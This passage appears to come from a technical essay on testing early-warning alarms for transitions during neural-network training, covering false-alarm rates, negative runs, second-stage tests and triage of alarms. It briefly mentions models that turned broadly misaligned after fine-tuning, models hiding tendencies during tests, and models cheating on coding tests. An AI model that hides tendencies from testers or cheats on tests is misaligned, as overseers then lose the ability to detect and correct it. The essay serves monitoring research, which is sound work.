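Engineers judge such a scheme by its *average run length*, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before it signals. This should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. Three-sigma limits in both directions give one false alarm about every 370 readings on average, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. A CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* of about 4.8 has the same average. By a standard approximation, this CUSUM takes about 10 readings to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, while the three-sigma limits take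 about 44. Individual run lengths vary widely around the average. In one of SigmaXL's examples, the median time to a false alarm is only 255 readings.

An average of 370 readings between false alarms means about 60 noise alarms per run, since a run has 22,176 readings. To reduce this to one, looking only for rises, the engineer could use a limit of 3.9 sigma for single readings. That limit would take more than 500 checkpoints on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and the run has only 154. A CUSUM on each component, with *h* raised to about 8, would detect it after about 17. This is much faster for slow changes, although 17 checkpoints is still a large part of any lead time. The CUSUM has no advantage for a sudden jump of 5 sigma, since it usually takes two readings to detect the jump and the simple limit takes one.

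CUSUM depends more than a simple limit does on knowing what value to expect. The LLC of a healthy model may rise gradually for much of its training, and a CUSUM with a fixed expected value will add up this drift until it fires. The engineer has to subtract a forecast of the normal trend, and errors in the forecast also accumulate. Errors shared by neighbouring checkpoints accumulate too. An error of 1.5 sigma that persists for six checkpoints adds 6 to the sum although nothing has changed.

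A simpler way to combine readings is to require several in a row above a limit. If errors are independent, the probability that two consecutive quiet readings both exceed three sigma is 0.00135², or about 1 in 550,000. The chance of a noise alarm anywhere in the run is then about 4%, close to that of the 4.6-sigma limit. But a lasting rise of 4 sigma triggers the two-reading rule within two checkpoints 71% of the time, compared with 48% for the stricter limit. The rule can't trigger at the first reading after a change, and it misses changes that last for only one reading.

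The rule's advantage also depends on the noise being independent from one checkpoint to the next. If one noisy reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the rule raises about 15 noise alarms per run instead of 0.04. Measuring each checkpoint with new random numbers should help keep the noise independent.

### A detector for grokking

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tested a rule of this kind in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* and reported its detections, false alarms and lead times together. The rule was meant to warn of grokking, a network's delayed and usually sudden improvement on new examples. They trained small transformers, with two layers in the main experiments, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. They used 40% of the possible sums for training and dated grokking to the first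 step at which a model solved more than 99% of the others.

Whether a model grokked within the 6,000 training steps depended largely on *weight decay*, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero. With medium weight decay, models grokked after about 3,400 steps on average. Models trained without it memorised their training examples but did not generalise within the 6,000 steps.

Wang and colleagues derived the warning signal from the model's outputs. Every two steps, they recorded the log-probability that the model gave to the correct answer for each of 100 fixed training examples. They summarised the spread of these values by 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. For each window of 500 steps, they fitted a linear rule that predicts how the percentiles change from one moment to the next. The signal is the *residual*, the size of the rule's errors relative to the size of the data.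 It is low while the outputs change regularly and high when they stop doing so.

The selected alarm fires when the residual exceeds 10 times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers by rule of thumb and did not tune them on the test runs. The test had 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not, and an alarm counted as a detection only if it came before grokking. The last column of the table shows what precision would be if only 1 run in 1,000 contained the target event.

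| Rule | Detected before grokking | False alarms per run without grokking | Median lead time | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One window above 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 (100%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1,774 steps | 31% | 0.11% |
| Two windows above 10 times baseline | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 1,068 steps | 40% | 0.16% |
| One window above 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | not reported | 40% | 0.16% |

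The most sensitive rule gives the longest warning, but it fires on almost every run. The selected rule's median lead time is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. The median excludes a grokking run in which the alarm came too late, and including that run lowers it to 574 steps.

With so few runs, the rates are very imprecise. The 95% intervals for the selected rule are 28% to 99.5% for detection and 21% to 79% for false alarms. The rule fired on 10 of the 17 runs, counting only firings before grokking in the runs that grokked. Ten runs chosen at random would include at least four of the five grokking runs 28% of the time.

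The area under the ROC curve gives a much better impression. In about 93% of pairs, a run that grokked had a higher alarm score than one that did not. But this figure covers all thresholds and doesn't account for whether the alarm came in time, so a signal can do very well on it and still be useless as a warning. It also depends on how one scores a run. When Wang and colleagues scored 22 runs by their highest residual, the figure was 41%, which is worse than chance. When they used the total size of the parameters, it was 98%. Yet when they set an alarm on each signal, using other runs to aim for the same false-alarm rate, the residual detected three of four grokking runs in advance and parameter size detected none.

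At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the selected rule would raise about 620 false alarms for each true one. It could still be worth using under the cost rule. Suppose that a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 1,000, and that one run in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 1,000 runs, investigating every run would give a loss of 999 units from needless work, and investigating none would give a loss of 1,000. The selected rule would give a loss of about 500 units from false alarms and 200 from expected misses, or 700 in total. The total would be 916 for the more sensitive rule and 850 for the stricter one. But if a miss counted as only 100 units, ignoring all three alarms would give the smallest loss.

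These figures apply to short runs. A run of 12 windows has 11 pairs of consecutive windows that could both exceed the limit, so a false-alarm rate of 50% per run corresponds to roughly 6% per pair. At that rate, a run of 100 windows would almost certainly raise a false alarm. An alarm that counts as false in a run of 6,000 steps might look like a very early warning in a longer run, because some models without weight decay generalised after more than 500,000 steps.

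Wang and colleagues also had the software halve the learning rate when the alarm fired, to try to make grokking happen sooner. This did not reliably help, and one of the ten runs never grokked, whereas halving the rate at a fixed or random time caused no such failures. An automatic response can therefore do damage, which should count as part of the harm from a false alarm.

The threshold did not work even on other runs of the same experiment. On a second set of 5 grokking runs and 11 others, with different random seeds, the selected rule never fired. Across both sets, it detected 4 of 10 grokking runs and fired on 6 of the 23 others. The combined likelihood ratio is about 1.5, nearly the same as in the first set alone, but an engineer who had seen only one set would have expected either far too many alarms or none.

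## Testing the alarm on runs where nothing happens

Wang and colleagues could calculate a false-alarm rate because 12 of their 17 test runs never grokked. Many researchers test a warning signal only on runs where they already know a transition took place, so they can count misses but learn almost nothing about false alarms.

### Why firing before a known transition proves little

Suppose an alarm fires at random, on average once every 1,000 training steps, regardless of what the model is learning. A researcher tests it on 100 runs in which induction heads form and counts a detection if it fires at least once in the 2,000 steps beforehand. The chance of no firing in 2,000 steps is e^−2, or about 14%, so the researcher counts about 86 detections. In those runs, the first firing comes on average about 1,300 steps before the transition. To discover that the alarm is worthless, the researcher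 would have to test it on 2,000-step stretches without a transition, where it also fires at least once in about 86% of cases.

An alarm that always goes off at the same step can do even better. If no network groks before step 10,000, an alarm set for step 5,000 precedes every case of grokking by at least 5,000 steps, but it also goes off in every network that never groks.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

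Ecologists ran into this problem when they tried to predict the collapse of lakes, fisheries and coral reefs. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare it to a mistake in a criminal trial. A mathematics instructor testified that the probability of a randomly chosen person matching the witness's description was less than 1 in 12 million. The lower courts took this as proof of guilt, confusing the probability that an innocent person matches the evidence with the probability that a person who matches is innocent. In a city of millions, several people might match. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

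The ecological signals assume that an ecosystem recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. Its fluctuations should therefore become larger (higher *variance*) and last longer (higher *autocorrelation*). Researchers often test these signals on historical collapses, but some ecosystems collapse by chance, without first becoming less stable. Any particular ecosystem is very unlikely to collapse this way, but these tests use only ecosystems that did collapse, and chance collapses may be a sizeable share of those.

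Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population with random births and deaths. It tends to return to a healthy size, but if it falls below a certain threshold, it shrinks until it dies out. They kept all the parameters constant, so no tipping point was approaching and there was nothing to warn of. In 266 simulations the population still collapsed by bad luck. (The preprint gives the total number of simulations as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, but the comparison does not depend on it.)

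They then examined 500 consecutive readings from before each collapse, ending while the population was still above the threshold. They calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window and measured the trend in each with *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 for a steady rise, 0 for no trend and −1 for a steady fall. Many of the populations that collapsed had much stronger rising trends than identical populations that survived. A population above the threshold is constantly pulled back towards its healthy size, so it can collapse by chance only through a quick string of losses, which raises both the variance and the autocorrelation.

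Boettiger and Hastings do not count these as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because a collapse was still unlikely when the warning came. Other populations could make similar excursions and recover, and a researcher who studies only collapses would never see those populations.

A stricter test avoided the problem in these simulations. The researchers fitted an equation with a parameter for steady movement towards a tipping point, and none of its 266 estimates differed from zero. They warn that this method may also be subject to the fallacy. Experiments with many replicates avoid it entirely, because the experimenter sees all the outcomes.

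The analogy with training is imperfect because induction heads do not form by chance. But if researchers select stretches of training because a transition followed, they too will miss the times when the same signal rose and no transition followed. However, they can rerun a small model's training hundreds of times, which is impossible with a lake's history.

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings complain that proposals for early-warning methods rarely state their expected error rates. They also criticise the usual significance test for Kendall's τ because it assumes independent readings, although neighbouring windows share most of their data. With enough readings, the test will find a significant trend whether or not there is any warning. The same problem affects signals calculated over a sliding window of training steps.

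When there are no replicates, the researchers fit two models to the one available series. The system's pull towards its normal value stays constant in one model and weakens steadily in the other. They then simulate 500 new series from each model and count how often the signal fires. They found that error rates for common signals can be "quite severe" even under favourable assumptions. A developer with only one large training run could estimate noise alarms in a similar way. But the simulated series would contain only ordinary drift and noise, so the developer would still need real negative runs to learn about benign alarms.

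### Signals without a false-alarm count

Hennick and Corlouer test their spectral signal in four very different settings, which is a good way to check whether it responds to more than one kind of transition. But all four settings contain a known transition. Howe (2026) says in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that Hennick and Corlouer report no false-alarm rate, lead time or comparison with simpler signals. Howe developed a different spectral signal that at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it then fired on new runs in which the event never happened. That result is a reason to test Hennick and Corlouer's signal on runs without a transition, but it is not evidence that their signal would fail.

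Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a signal for grokking based on how a network represents its inputs. In modular addition, for example, all pairs of numbers with the same answer form a class. The signal is

average squared distance between class centres / average squared distance of examples from their own centre.

The alarm tracks a ratio that rises when examples with the same answer move closer together and those with different answers move apart. It fires when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs with different random seeds, the alarm always fired before grokking, on average 950 steps earlier. But every run that Golwala left undisturbed went on to grok, so the experiments provide no false-alarm rate.

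The alarm did not always come before grokking. When the network trained on 40% of the possible examples, it grokked at step 3,000 and the alarm came 500 steps later. With 50%, both happened at step 3,100. Golwala suggests that with so much data the network reorganises its representations and generalises at almost the same time. The alarm also could not have given a useful warning in these runs, because its rule needs the reading at step 3,000 as a baseline. In another five runs, accuracy on new examples 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%, so an engineer would not have known how soon to expect grokking.

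*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) bases its alarm on the *commutator defect*. To measure it, Xu trains the model for one step on batch A and then one on batch B. He then returns to the starting point and trains on the same batches in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two results, scaled by the step sizes. It is zero if the order makes no difference and large if the slope of the loss changes quickly from place to place. The alarm fires when the defect exceeds both 20 and 10 times its early value.

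Xu tested the alarm on two tasks: translating simple commands into sequences of actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On the command task, the alarm preceded grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. In the slowest of these runs, the alarm fired at step 3,000 and grokking occurred at step 115,000. Xu calls this a 97% advance warning window.

A long lead time like this is less impressive than it looks, because alarm times varied by a factor of about 4 across the command runs, while grokking times varied by a factor of almost 70. In three bracket runs with the same settings, the alarm always fired at step 200, but grokking followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

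Xu also finds that lead time grows faster than the time to grokking. On the command task, it grows roughly as the 1.18th power of the time to grokking. An alarm that always fired at step 1,000 would show nearly the same pattern. It would give 1,000 steps of warning in a run that grokked at step 2,000, and 99,000 steps in one that grokked at step 100,000. The lead time would grow 99-fold while the time to grokking grew 50-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.17.

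Xu included six control runs without weight decay, none of which grokked, and describes this as "no false positives". But a false positive is an alarm in a run that does not grok, and Xu does not report how often the alarm fired in those six runs. Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic suggests it might have fired, since the corresponding measure of curvature rose 30- to 50-fold in runs that never grokked, well above the tenfold threshold that forms part of the rule.

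Other experiments by Xu give better evidence that the defect is connected with grokking. Training changes meant to suppress the defect delayed or prevented grokking on every task. Changes that increased the defect sometimes made grokking happen earlier. But even if grokking requires a large defect, many runs that never grok may also have one.

### A measure that fires in every run

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a simple network with one hidden layer and a small transformer on modular addition, and counted alarms in negative runs. These were five runs of the simple network on randomly shuffled answers, which leave no rule to discover, and seven runs in which the transformer memorised its examples but did not generalise within 25,000 steps.

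As a network learns to solve this task, its hidden units come to respond to the input numbers in regular waves. One of Mehendale and Chopra's signals, the *Fourier inverse participation ratio*, or Fourier IPR, measures how close each unit is to a single wave. It is 0.5 for a perfect wave and about 0.02 to 0.03 for unstructured weights. Earlier researchers had shown that it rises during grokking. The alarm fires when a signal rises three standard deviations above its average over an initial baseline window.

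| Network and signal | Baseline window | Early alarms in runs that grokked | Alarms in runs that did not | Median lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple network, Fourier IPR | 2,500 steps | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 steps |
| Simple network, Fourier IPR | 5,000 steps | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 steps |
| Simple network, Fourier IPR | 10,000 steps | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 steps |
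| Simple network, gradient norm | 2,500 steps | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 steps |
| Simple network, gradient norm | 5,000 steps | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 steps |
| Simple network, gradient norm | 10,000 steps | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 steps |
| Transformer, Fourier IPR | 5,000 steps | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 steps |

In the simple network, the Fourier IPR alarm nearly always fired as soon as the baseline window ended, so the researchers' choice of window determined the lead time. The network grokked at about step 12,600, and the alarm detected all 15 cases with 10,000 steps to spare, which would have looked excellent without the negative runs.

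Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of signal, window and threshold on the simple network. Only one combination, which used the gradient norm (the steepness of the loss) with a window of 5,000 steps, detected every case of grokking early without a false alarm. They call this result exploratory because they tried so many combinations. If each setting had a 50% chance of firing on any negative run, the chance of staying silent in all five would be 1 in 32, so about two of the 63 would do so by luck. Another reason for doubt is that both a shorter and a longer window brought the false alarms back, as the table shows.

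Negative runs can also show that a signal has an unrelated cause. Researchers had linked grokking to a fall in *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses. In the transformer, effective rank fell sharply in the first 4,000 steps because weight decay was shrinking the random initial weights. An alarm based on this fall would have gone off thousands of steps before grokking, but for an unrelated reason. A second fall did accompany grokking, but Mehendale and Chopra found that it was steepest about 900 steps after the network had generalised, too late for a warning.

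### Howe's forecasting experiments

Howe's preprint tests an alarm on negative runs much more thoroughly. The work is unreplicated, and its one author trained small models on a single graphics card, so the numbers need confirmation, but the design is a useful example of how to do such a test.

Howe tried to forecast when a model would acquire induction. The alarm monitors the first part of the induction circuit, a head that attends to the previous token, and fires when such a head's score reaches 0.10. The model counts as having acquired induction when its improvement on repeated sequences reaches 2 nats in two consecutive tests.

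The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They trained on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and some passages repeat. Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten trained on the same language without repetition, so they had nothing to learn induction from. The other five had only one layer, too few for the induction circuit.

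All 30 ordinary models acquired induction, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm fired before they did so in every case, with a median lead time of 975 steps and a range of 825 to 1,125. Models in which it fired earlier also tended to acquire induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm did not fire in any of the 15 negative runs. In the ten negative runs without repetition, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061.

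An alarm based on the training loss achieved the same rank correlation with a median lead time of only 50 steps. It ranked the runs correctly because it detected induction just as induction was forming. A high correlation between alarm times and event times is therefore not enough to show that an alarm gives early warning. Howe had planned to judge the signals by correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake.

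### Blind tests of the forecast

Howe used half of the 30 runs to turn the alarm into a forecast that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps later. The forecast was correct for all 15 remaining runs. Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new configurations. It was correct in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. Each test also included three negative runs, and none triggered the alarm.

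Further experiments showed that the forecast had succeeded partly because these changes had barely affected the speed of learning. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the event. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the event. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one, predicting the event at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. This prediction was correct in all five runs of a third blind test, which used a new learning rate.

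The proportional forecast is much less precise. If the alarm fires at step 5,500, the forecast puts the event between about steps 6,100 and 7,500, an interval of 1,400 steps. The event times of all 30 original runs span only 1,750 steps, so five successes are weak evidence that the rule can predict the timing of an individual run. The actual ratios in that test ranged only from 1.16 to 1.23, so a narrower interval might also have worked.

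The previous-token head also formed before induction in public checkpoints from three model families that Howe did not train (Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2). This evidence is limited because the checkpoints are far apart and all of these models acquired induction, so there are no negative runs among them.

### The trap language

The alarm stayed silent in the first set of negative runs because a previous-token head was of no use to those models. Howe had wrongly expected the head to form anyway and cause false alarms. The next step was to design a "trap" language in which the head helps with ordinary prediction, so that training favors the head even if the model can never acquire induction.

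In this language, the alarm fired on all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. These were benign alarms, because the head had formed but served a different function.

Before the experiment, Howe fixed a rule that fired only when the same test showed both a previous-token head and the model starting to improve on repeated sequences. The rule fired on none of the 10 blocked runs. In 10 runs that could acquire induction, it fired a median of 1,900 steps before the event and ranked the runs perfectly. Neither sign was reliable alone, since the slight improvement also caused temporary false alarms in two runs.

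Requiring two signs prevented a false alarm on the trap that Howe built, but a different language might produce both signs without induction. Finding a good negative run can also take as much work as finding a good signal. Howe had to design the trap three times. In one earlier version, the language was too hard to learn and training did not favor forming the head. In another, there was so much else to learn that induction did not appear in time.

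The second sign is also a change in behaviour. That is acceptable for induction, which a researcher can test directly. But a developer could not use such a rule for a tendency that has no visible early form, or that the model hides during tests.

### When the training recipe changes

Howe first developed the method on 466 grokking runs, some with small transformers learning modular arithmetic and some with simple networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. In the digit experiments under normal conditions, an alarm that combined several signals had a median lead time of 10,400 steps, 60% of the delay before grokking, and raised no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure.

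The alarm avoided false positives partly by taking the overall size of the weights into account. Howe then tested it on runs where the weights were held at a size at which ordinary networks never generalise. These networks did generalise, but the alarm no longer gave useful warning, because the new training recipe disrupted the features that had suppressed false alarms. A simpler signal, based only on what the network represented, still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms on negative runs that resembled successful ones.

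This is a serious problem because developers often change the recipe. An engineer who adjusts an alarm until it stops going off on familiar runs may make it useless when something new happens. Howe partly solved this by combining the simpler signal with a range of weight sizes that earlier experiments had shown to allow generalisation. This version gave 12,400 steps of warning under the changed recipe and missed no cases, but it depended on knowing how weight size affects grokking. Developers have no comparable knowledge about most dangerous capabilities.

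### What Howe got wrong

Howe publishes a list of eleven ideas, predictions and rules that failed. Four of them met conditions that Howe had set in advance for rejecting an idea. Howe recorded the plans in a public code repository before running the experiments, which makes failures harder to hide, though no independent registry holds the plans.

On one set of arithmetic runs, no alarm could keep its false-alarm rate below 5%. The negative runs had formed the right structure, but something else stopped them from generalising, and they showed stronger signs of progress than the successful runs did before grokking. Thresholds fitted to either the arithmetic runs or the digit runs did not work on the other set. The spectral signal with the 34,200-step lead largely detected Howe's interventions in the training, not the approach of grokking.

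Some failures came from the way Howe set up the tests. At first, Howe defined an event as reaching half of a run's maximum score, but a single outlier late in training could change that maximum and move the event. Howe also once set a threshold using only one negative run and got a meaningless result. Since then, Howe has required at least five negative runs in both the data used to set the threshold and the data used to test it.

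### What a few silent runs can show

If an alarm stays silent in *n* independent negative runs, the highest false-alarm rate per run that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the exact version of the rule of three, which overstates the limit when there are few runs.

| Negative runs, all silent | Upper limit for the false-alarm rate | Example |
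| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% | each of Howe's first two blind tests |
| 5 | 45% | Mehendale and Chopra's best setting |
| 10 | 26% | Howe's two-sign rule in the trap language |
| 33 | 9% | Howe's stated total |
| 59 | 5% | |
| 299 | 1% | |

A few runs are often enough to reject an alarm but not to approve one. The Fourier IPR fired in all five simple networks that could not generalise, so its true false-alarm rate on such networks is almost certainly above 55%. If it had not fired in any of the five, the rate could still have been as high as 45%.

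Even if the false-alarm rate is at most 9% per run, the alarm's precision could vary widely. Suppose one run in 100 contains the event and the alarm never misses it. Its precision would be 100% with no false alarms, but only about 10% with a false-alarm rate of 9%. These false-alarm rates also apply only to runs as short as Howe's.

Howe's total of 33 negative runs includes models without repetition, one-layer models, and models trained on the trap language. The limit of 9% applies only to future runs that resemble this mixture. The same formula would have put the simple alarm's false-alarm rate below 18% after the first 15 silent runs, yet the alarm fired in all 10 blocked runs of the trap language. Howe could have trained hundreds more models on the original language without finding this weakness. Beyond a certain point, a new kind of negative run is therefore more informative than another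 run of the same kind.

Researchers also need to check that a negative run really is negative. One of Mehendale and Chopra's seven transformers had the same settings as those that grokked, and might have needed more than 25,000 steps to grok, so an alarm in that run could have been an early warning. Their networks with shuffled answers avoid this problem because there is no pattern to learn.

A run in which the researcher deliberately prevents grokking has a different weakness, because it differs from an ordinary run in more than its outcome. A network trained without weight decay, for example, has larger weights throughout training. If an alarm stays silent in such a run, the reason may be the missing weight decay rather than the absence of grokking. The best negative runs are therefore as similar as possible to the runs that grok.

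### A test protocol

Most of the following steps come from Howe's recommendations, and the others follow from the problems described above.

1. Define the event by a fixed behavioural standard, and require the model to meet it several times in a row. One of Xu's runs first exceeded 98% accuracy at step 900 but did not stay above that level until step 11,900.
2. Train the model many times with different random seeds. Train a similar number of negative runs of several kinds, including some in which the structure behind the signal is useful for another purpose. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 5% per run, at least 59 negative runs are necessary, and all must be silent.
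3. Choose the signal, baseline and threshold on one part of these runs, and record every setting tried. Then fix the rule.
4. Apply it once to new runs, both positive and negative. Include changes in learning rate, batch size, data and model size.
5. Report the detection rate, the false-alarm rate with its upper limit, the length of the runs and the full range of lead times. Count late alarms as misses.
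6. Compare the alarm with a threshold on the ordinary loss and with a clock that fires at a fixed step. An alarm that does no better than these has no practical value.
7. Repeat the test when the training recipe changes.

A developer can do this with small models, but will probably train a frontier model only once. Howe acknowledges that frontier developers have no blocked versions of their largest runs for comparison. They would have to assume that an alarm tested on small models behaves similarly on large ones, but the failures after much smaller changes are a reason to doubt that assumption.

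The protocol also tests only whether an alarm can predict that a capability will appear. A perfect predictor of induction would raise a benign alarm in every healthy run. To test an alarm for danger, researchers would need positive runs that contain a dangerous transition and negative runs with many ordinary ones.

The emergent-misalignment experiments with GPT-4o suggest how to build a pair of training runs for testing an alarm. The model learns to write insecure code in both runs, but in one of them the users in the examples give a legitimate reason for wanting it. An alarm for danger should fire only on the run where they give no reason.

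## Sorting the alarms that fire

An alarm that is wrong 97% of the time can still be useful if a quick second test removes most of the false alarms before anyone begins a long investigation. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes how public-health programmes test for HIV this way. People first take a test that misses few infections, and only those who test positive take a second one that rarely gives a false positive. The second test can be more expensive because fewer people need it.

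### The arithmetic of a second test

In the running example, the first test leaves about 100 false alarms and 2.7 true ones. Suppose a second test detects 80% of dangerous transitions and fires on 5% of benign ones. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first test, about 5 false alarms and 2.2 true ones remain, so precision rises from 2.6% to 30%. The second test multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by its likelihood ratio, 0.80/0.05 = 16. But total detection falls from 90% to 72% (90% × 80%).

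The second test did better than raising the first alarm's threshold would have, because it adds new information. If the signal is normally distributed with the same spread for benign and dangerous transitions, a threshold that detects 72% of the dangerous ones would still produce about 12 false alarms.

### When the same cases fool both tests

The result depends on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the false-alarm rates of the two tests, the share of benign transitions on which both fire is

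*f*₁*f*₂ + *ρ*√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their results on benign transitions. Veterinary researchers use an equivalent formula in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which evaluates tests for an intestinal disease of sheep. The table applies it to the running example, keeping the second test's detection at 80%.

| Correlation on benign transitions | False alarms left, of 100 | Precision |
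| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 27 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 48 | 4% |
| 0.44 (the maximum) | 100 | 2% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the gain. At the maximum correlation, the second test fires on every benign transition that set off the first. It still discards a fifth of the true alarms, so precision is lower than with the first test alone.

Errors in real tests can be this dependent. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. Requiring two positive results therefore raised precision from 6.5% to only 11%, whereas independent errors would have raised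 it to about 42%. This is an unfavourable case, because repeating the same test also repeats whatever caused the first error.

Two measurements of a network's loss geometry could both give a false alarm for the same reason, since a cut in the learning rate or the formation of a large harmless circuit might shift both. A behavioural test is more likely to be wrong in different cases, although it will miss a tendency that the model doesn't show during testing.

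To measure the dependence, engineers can run both tests on the same benign transitions and compare how often the second fires when the first did and when it did not. If the two rates are similar, the errors are close to independent. If 5 of 100 false alarms from the first test pass the second, the 95% interval for the pass rate is about 2% to 11%, which is precise enough to be useful. Engineers would need to do the same for dangerous transitions, but examples of those are scarce. Fanshawe and colleagues had only 10 cancer patients, so their estimates of detection are uncertain. Engineers shouldn't assume independence just because nobody has measured the dependence. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, this assumption is common in medicine, partly because test manufacturers usually don't report how their tests' results are related.

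### The work of investigating

If each full investigation takes 20 hours, the 103 alarms would take about 2,050 hours, or a year's work for one person. The 20-hour figure is assumed, and investigating a circuit nobody has seen before could take much longer.

If the second test takes half an hour per alarm, running it on all of them takes about 50 hours. Investigating the 7 that pass takes about 145 more, bringing the total to just under 200. The time spent per dangerous transition found falls from about 760 hours to 90.

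The 96 alarms that fail the second test include 0.54 true ones on average, or about 1 in 180. Finding one would take roughly 3,500 hours. The cost rule justifies that effort if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, because almost 0.6% of these alarms are true and the rule requires 0.1%. In that case, investigators should use the second test to choose which alarms to investigate first, but not to close the others.

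### When alarms arrive faster than people can examine them

In a 13-week training run, 103 alarms would be about 8 a week. Two full-time investigators could examine 4 a week between them, so about half of the alarms would still be unexamined when training ended. If they always took the oldest first, they would reach an alarm from week 12 almost 12 weeks later, too late to use any lead time it had given.

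Queues form even when there is enough staff on average, because alarms don't arrive evenly. Let *u* be the share of the team's time spent on investigations. If alarms arrive at random and each takes equally long to investigate, the average wait is *u*/(2(1 − *u*)) times the length of one investigation. If each investigation takes half a day and the team is busy 80% of the time, an alarm waits one day on average. At 95%, the wait is almost five days. The wait is longer if alarms come in clusters, as they probably will.

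Taking the newest alarm first preserves the lead time of the alarms that people examine, but they may never get to some of the older ones. Pausing the run also preserves lead time, but it delays training. In computer security, a team that falls behind can miss signs of a real attack. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes language-model agents for sorting security alerts, cites the attack on the American retailer Target, where security software issued alerts that were missed among many irrelevant ones.

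A team that can't examine everything needs a better order than the order of arrival.

### Grouping alarms

So far, the example has assumed one alarm per transition. In a model with 144 monitored components, such as Pythia-1B in Ji and colleagues' study, one transition may set off many. If each transition set off 12, the team would receive over 1,200 alarms. If the software correctly merged the alarms from each transition, the team would have 103 cases again and lose little information.

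The simplest method merges alarms that fire at about the same time into one case, but unrelated transitions can coincide. If the 100 false alarms are spread at random over 100,000 steps and the software merges everything within the same 1,000-step window, a true alarm has a 63% chance of sharing its window with a false one. An investigator who finds the harmless explanation first may close the case without noticing the true alarm. A 100-step window reduces the chance to about 10%, but the alarms from one slow transition would be split across several cases. Also sorting by component helps less than one might expect, because much of the change in a component's readings can be a trend shared by the whole model.

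A better method also compares which inputs each change affects. If two alarms fire at the same time and involve the same inputs, they probably have a common cause. The POLCA clusters of Kangaslahti and colleagues already group inputs by the changes that affect them. Hennick and Corlouer get similar information from the top eigenvectors of their spectral signal, which identify examples whose losses rise and fall together.

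Someone still has to work out what the inputs in a group have in common. Kangaslahti and colleagues refined their automatic part-of-speech labels by hand after reading the ten examples closest to each cluster's centre. Part-of-speech labels work well for grammar, but they would not show that the inputs in a group all give the model a chance to deceive the user.

### Ranking by size

Sorting alarms by the size of the change, largest first, is easy and moves many noise alarms to the bottom, because random errors are usually smaller than major reorganisations. It also makes sense if a dangerous ability requires a large new structure. But dangerous transitions may be small, in which case this order puts them last. Even if size is unrelated to danger, a team with time to check only the top 40 of 103 alarms would find an average of 1.05 of the 2.7 dangerous transitions, the same as if it chose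 at random.

There is some evidence that large changes are often trivial. Du and Tang (2026) tracked a model's internal features through reinforcement learning in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* The changes were small and gradual, and mostly made the model more likely to produce formatting such as step breaks and final-answer markers. Ranking alarms by size would put these formatting changes near the top. The experiments covered only ordinary reinforcement learning, so they don't show how large a dangerous change would be.

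Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) give a more direct example in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They compared a language model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had become broadly misaligned. On ordinary user prompts, the average answer fell from 496 tokens to 68 after fine-tuning. The tendency to give harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of cases. A team that ranked these changes by how much of the model's output they affected would have investigated answer length first.

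### Ranking by affected inputs

The third order puts an alarm first if the change affects inputs that matter for safety, such as programming tasks with tests that the model could cheat on. Because this order uses the content of a change, it could bring a small but dangerous transition to the top.

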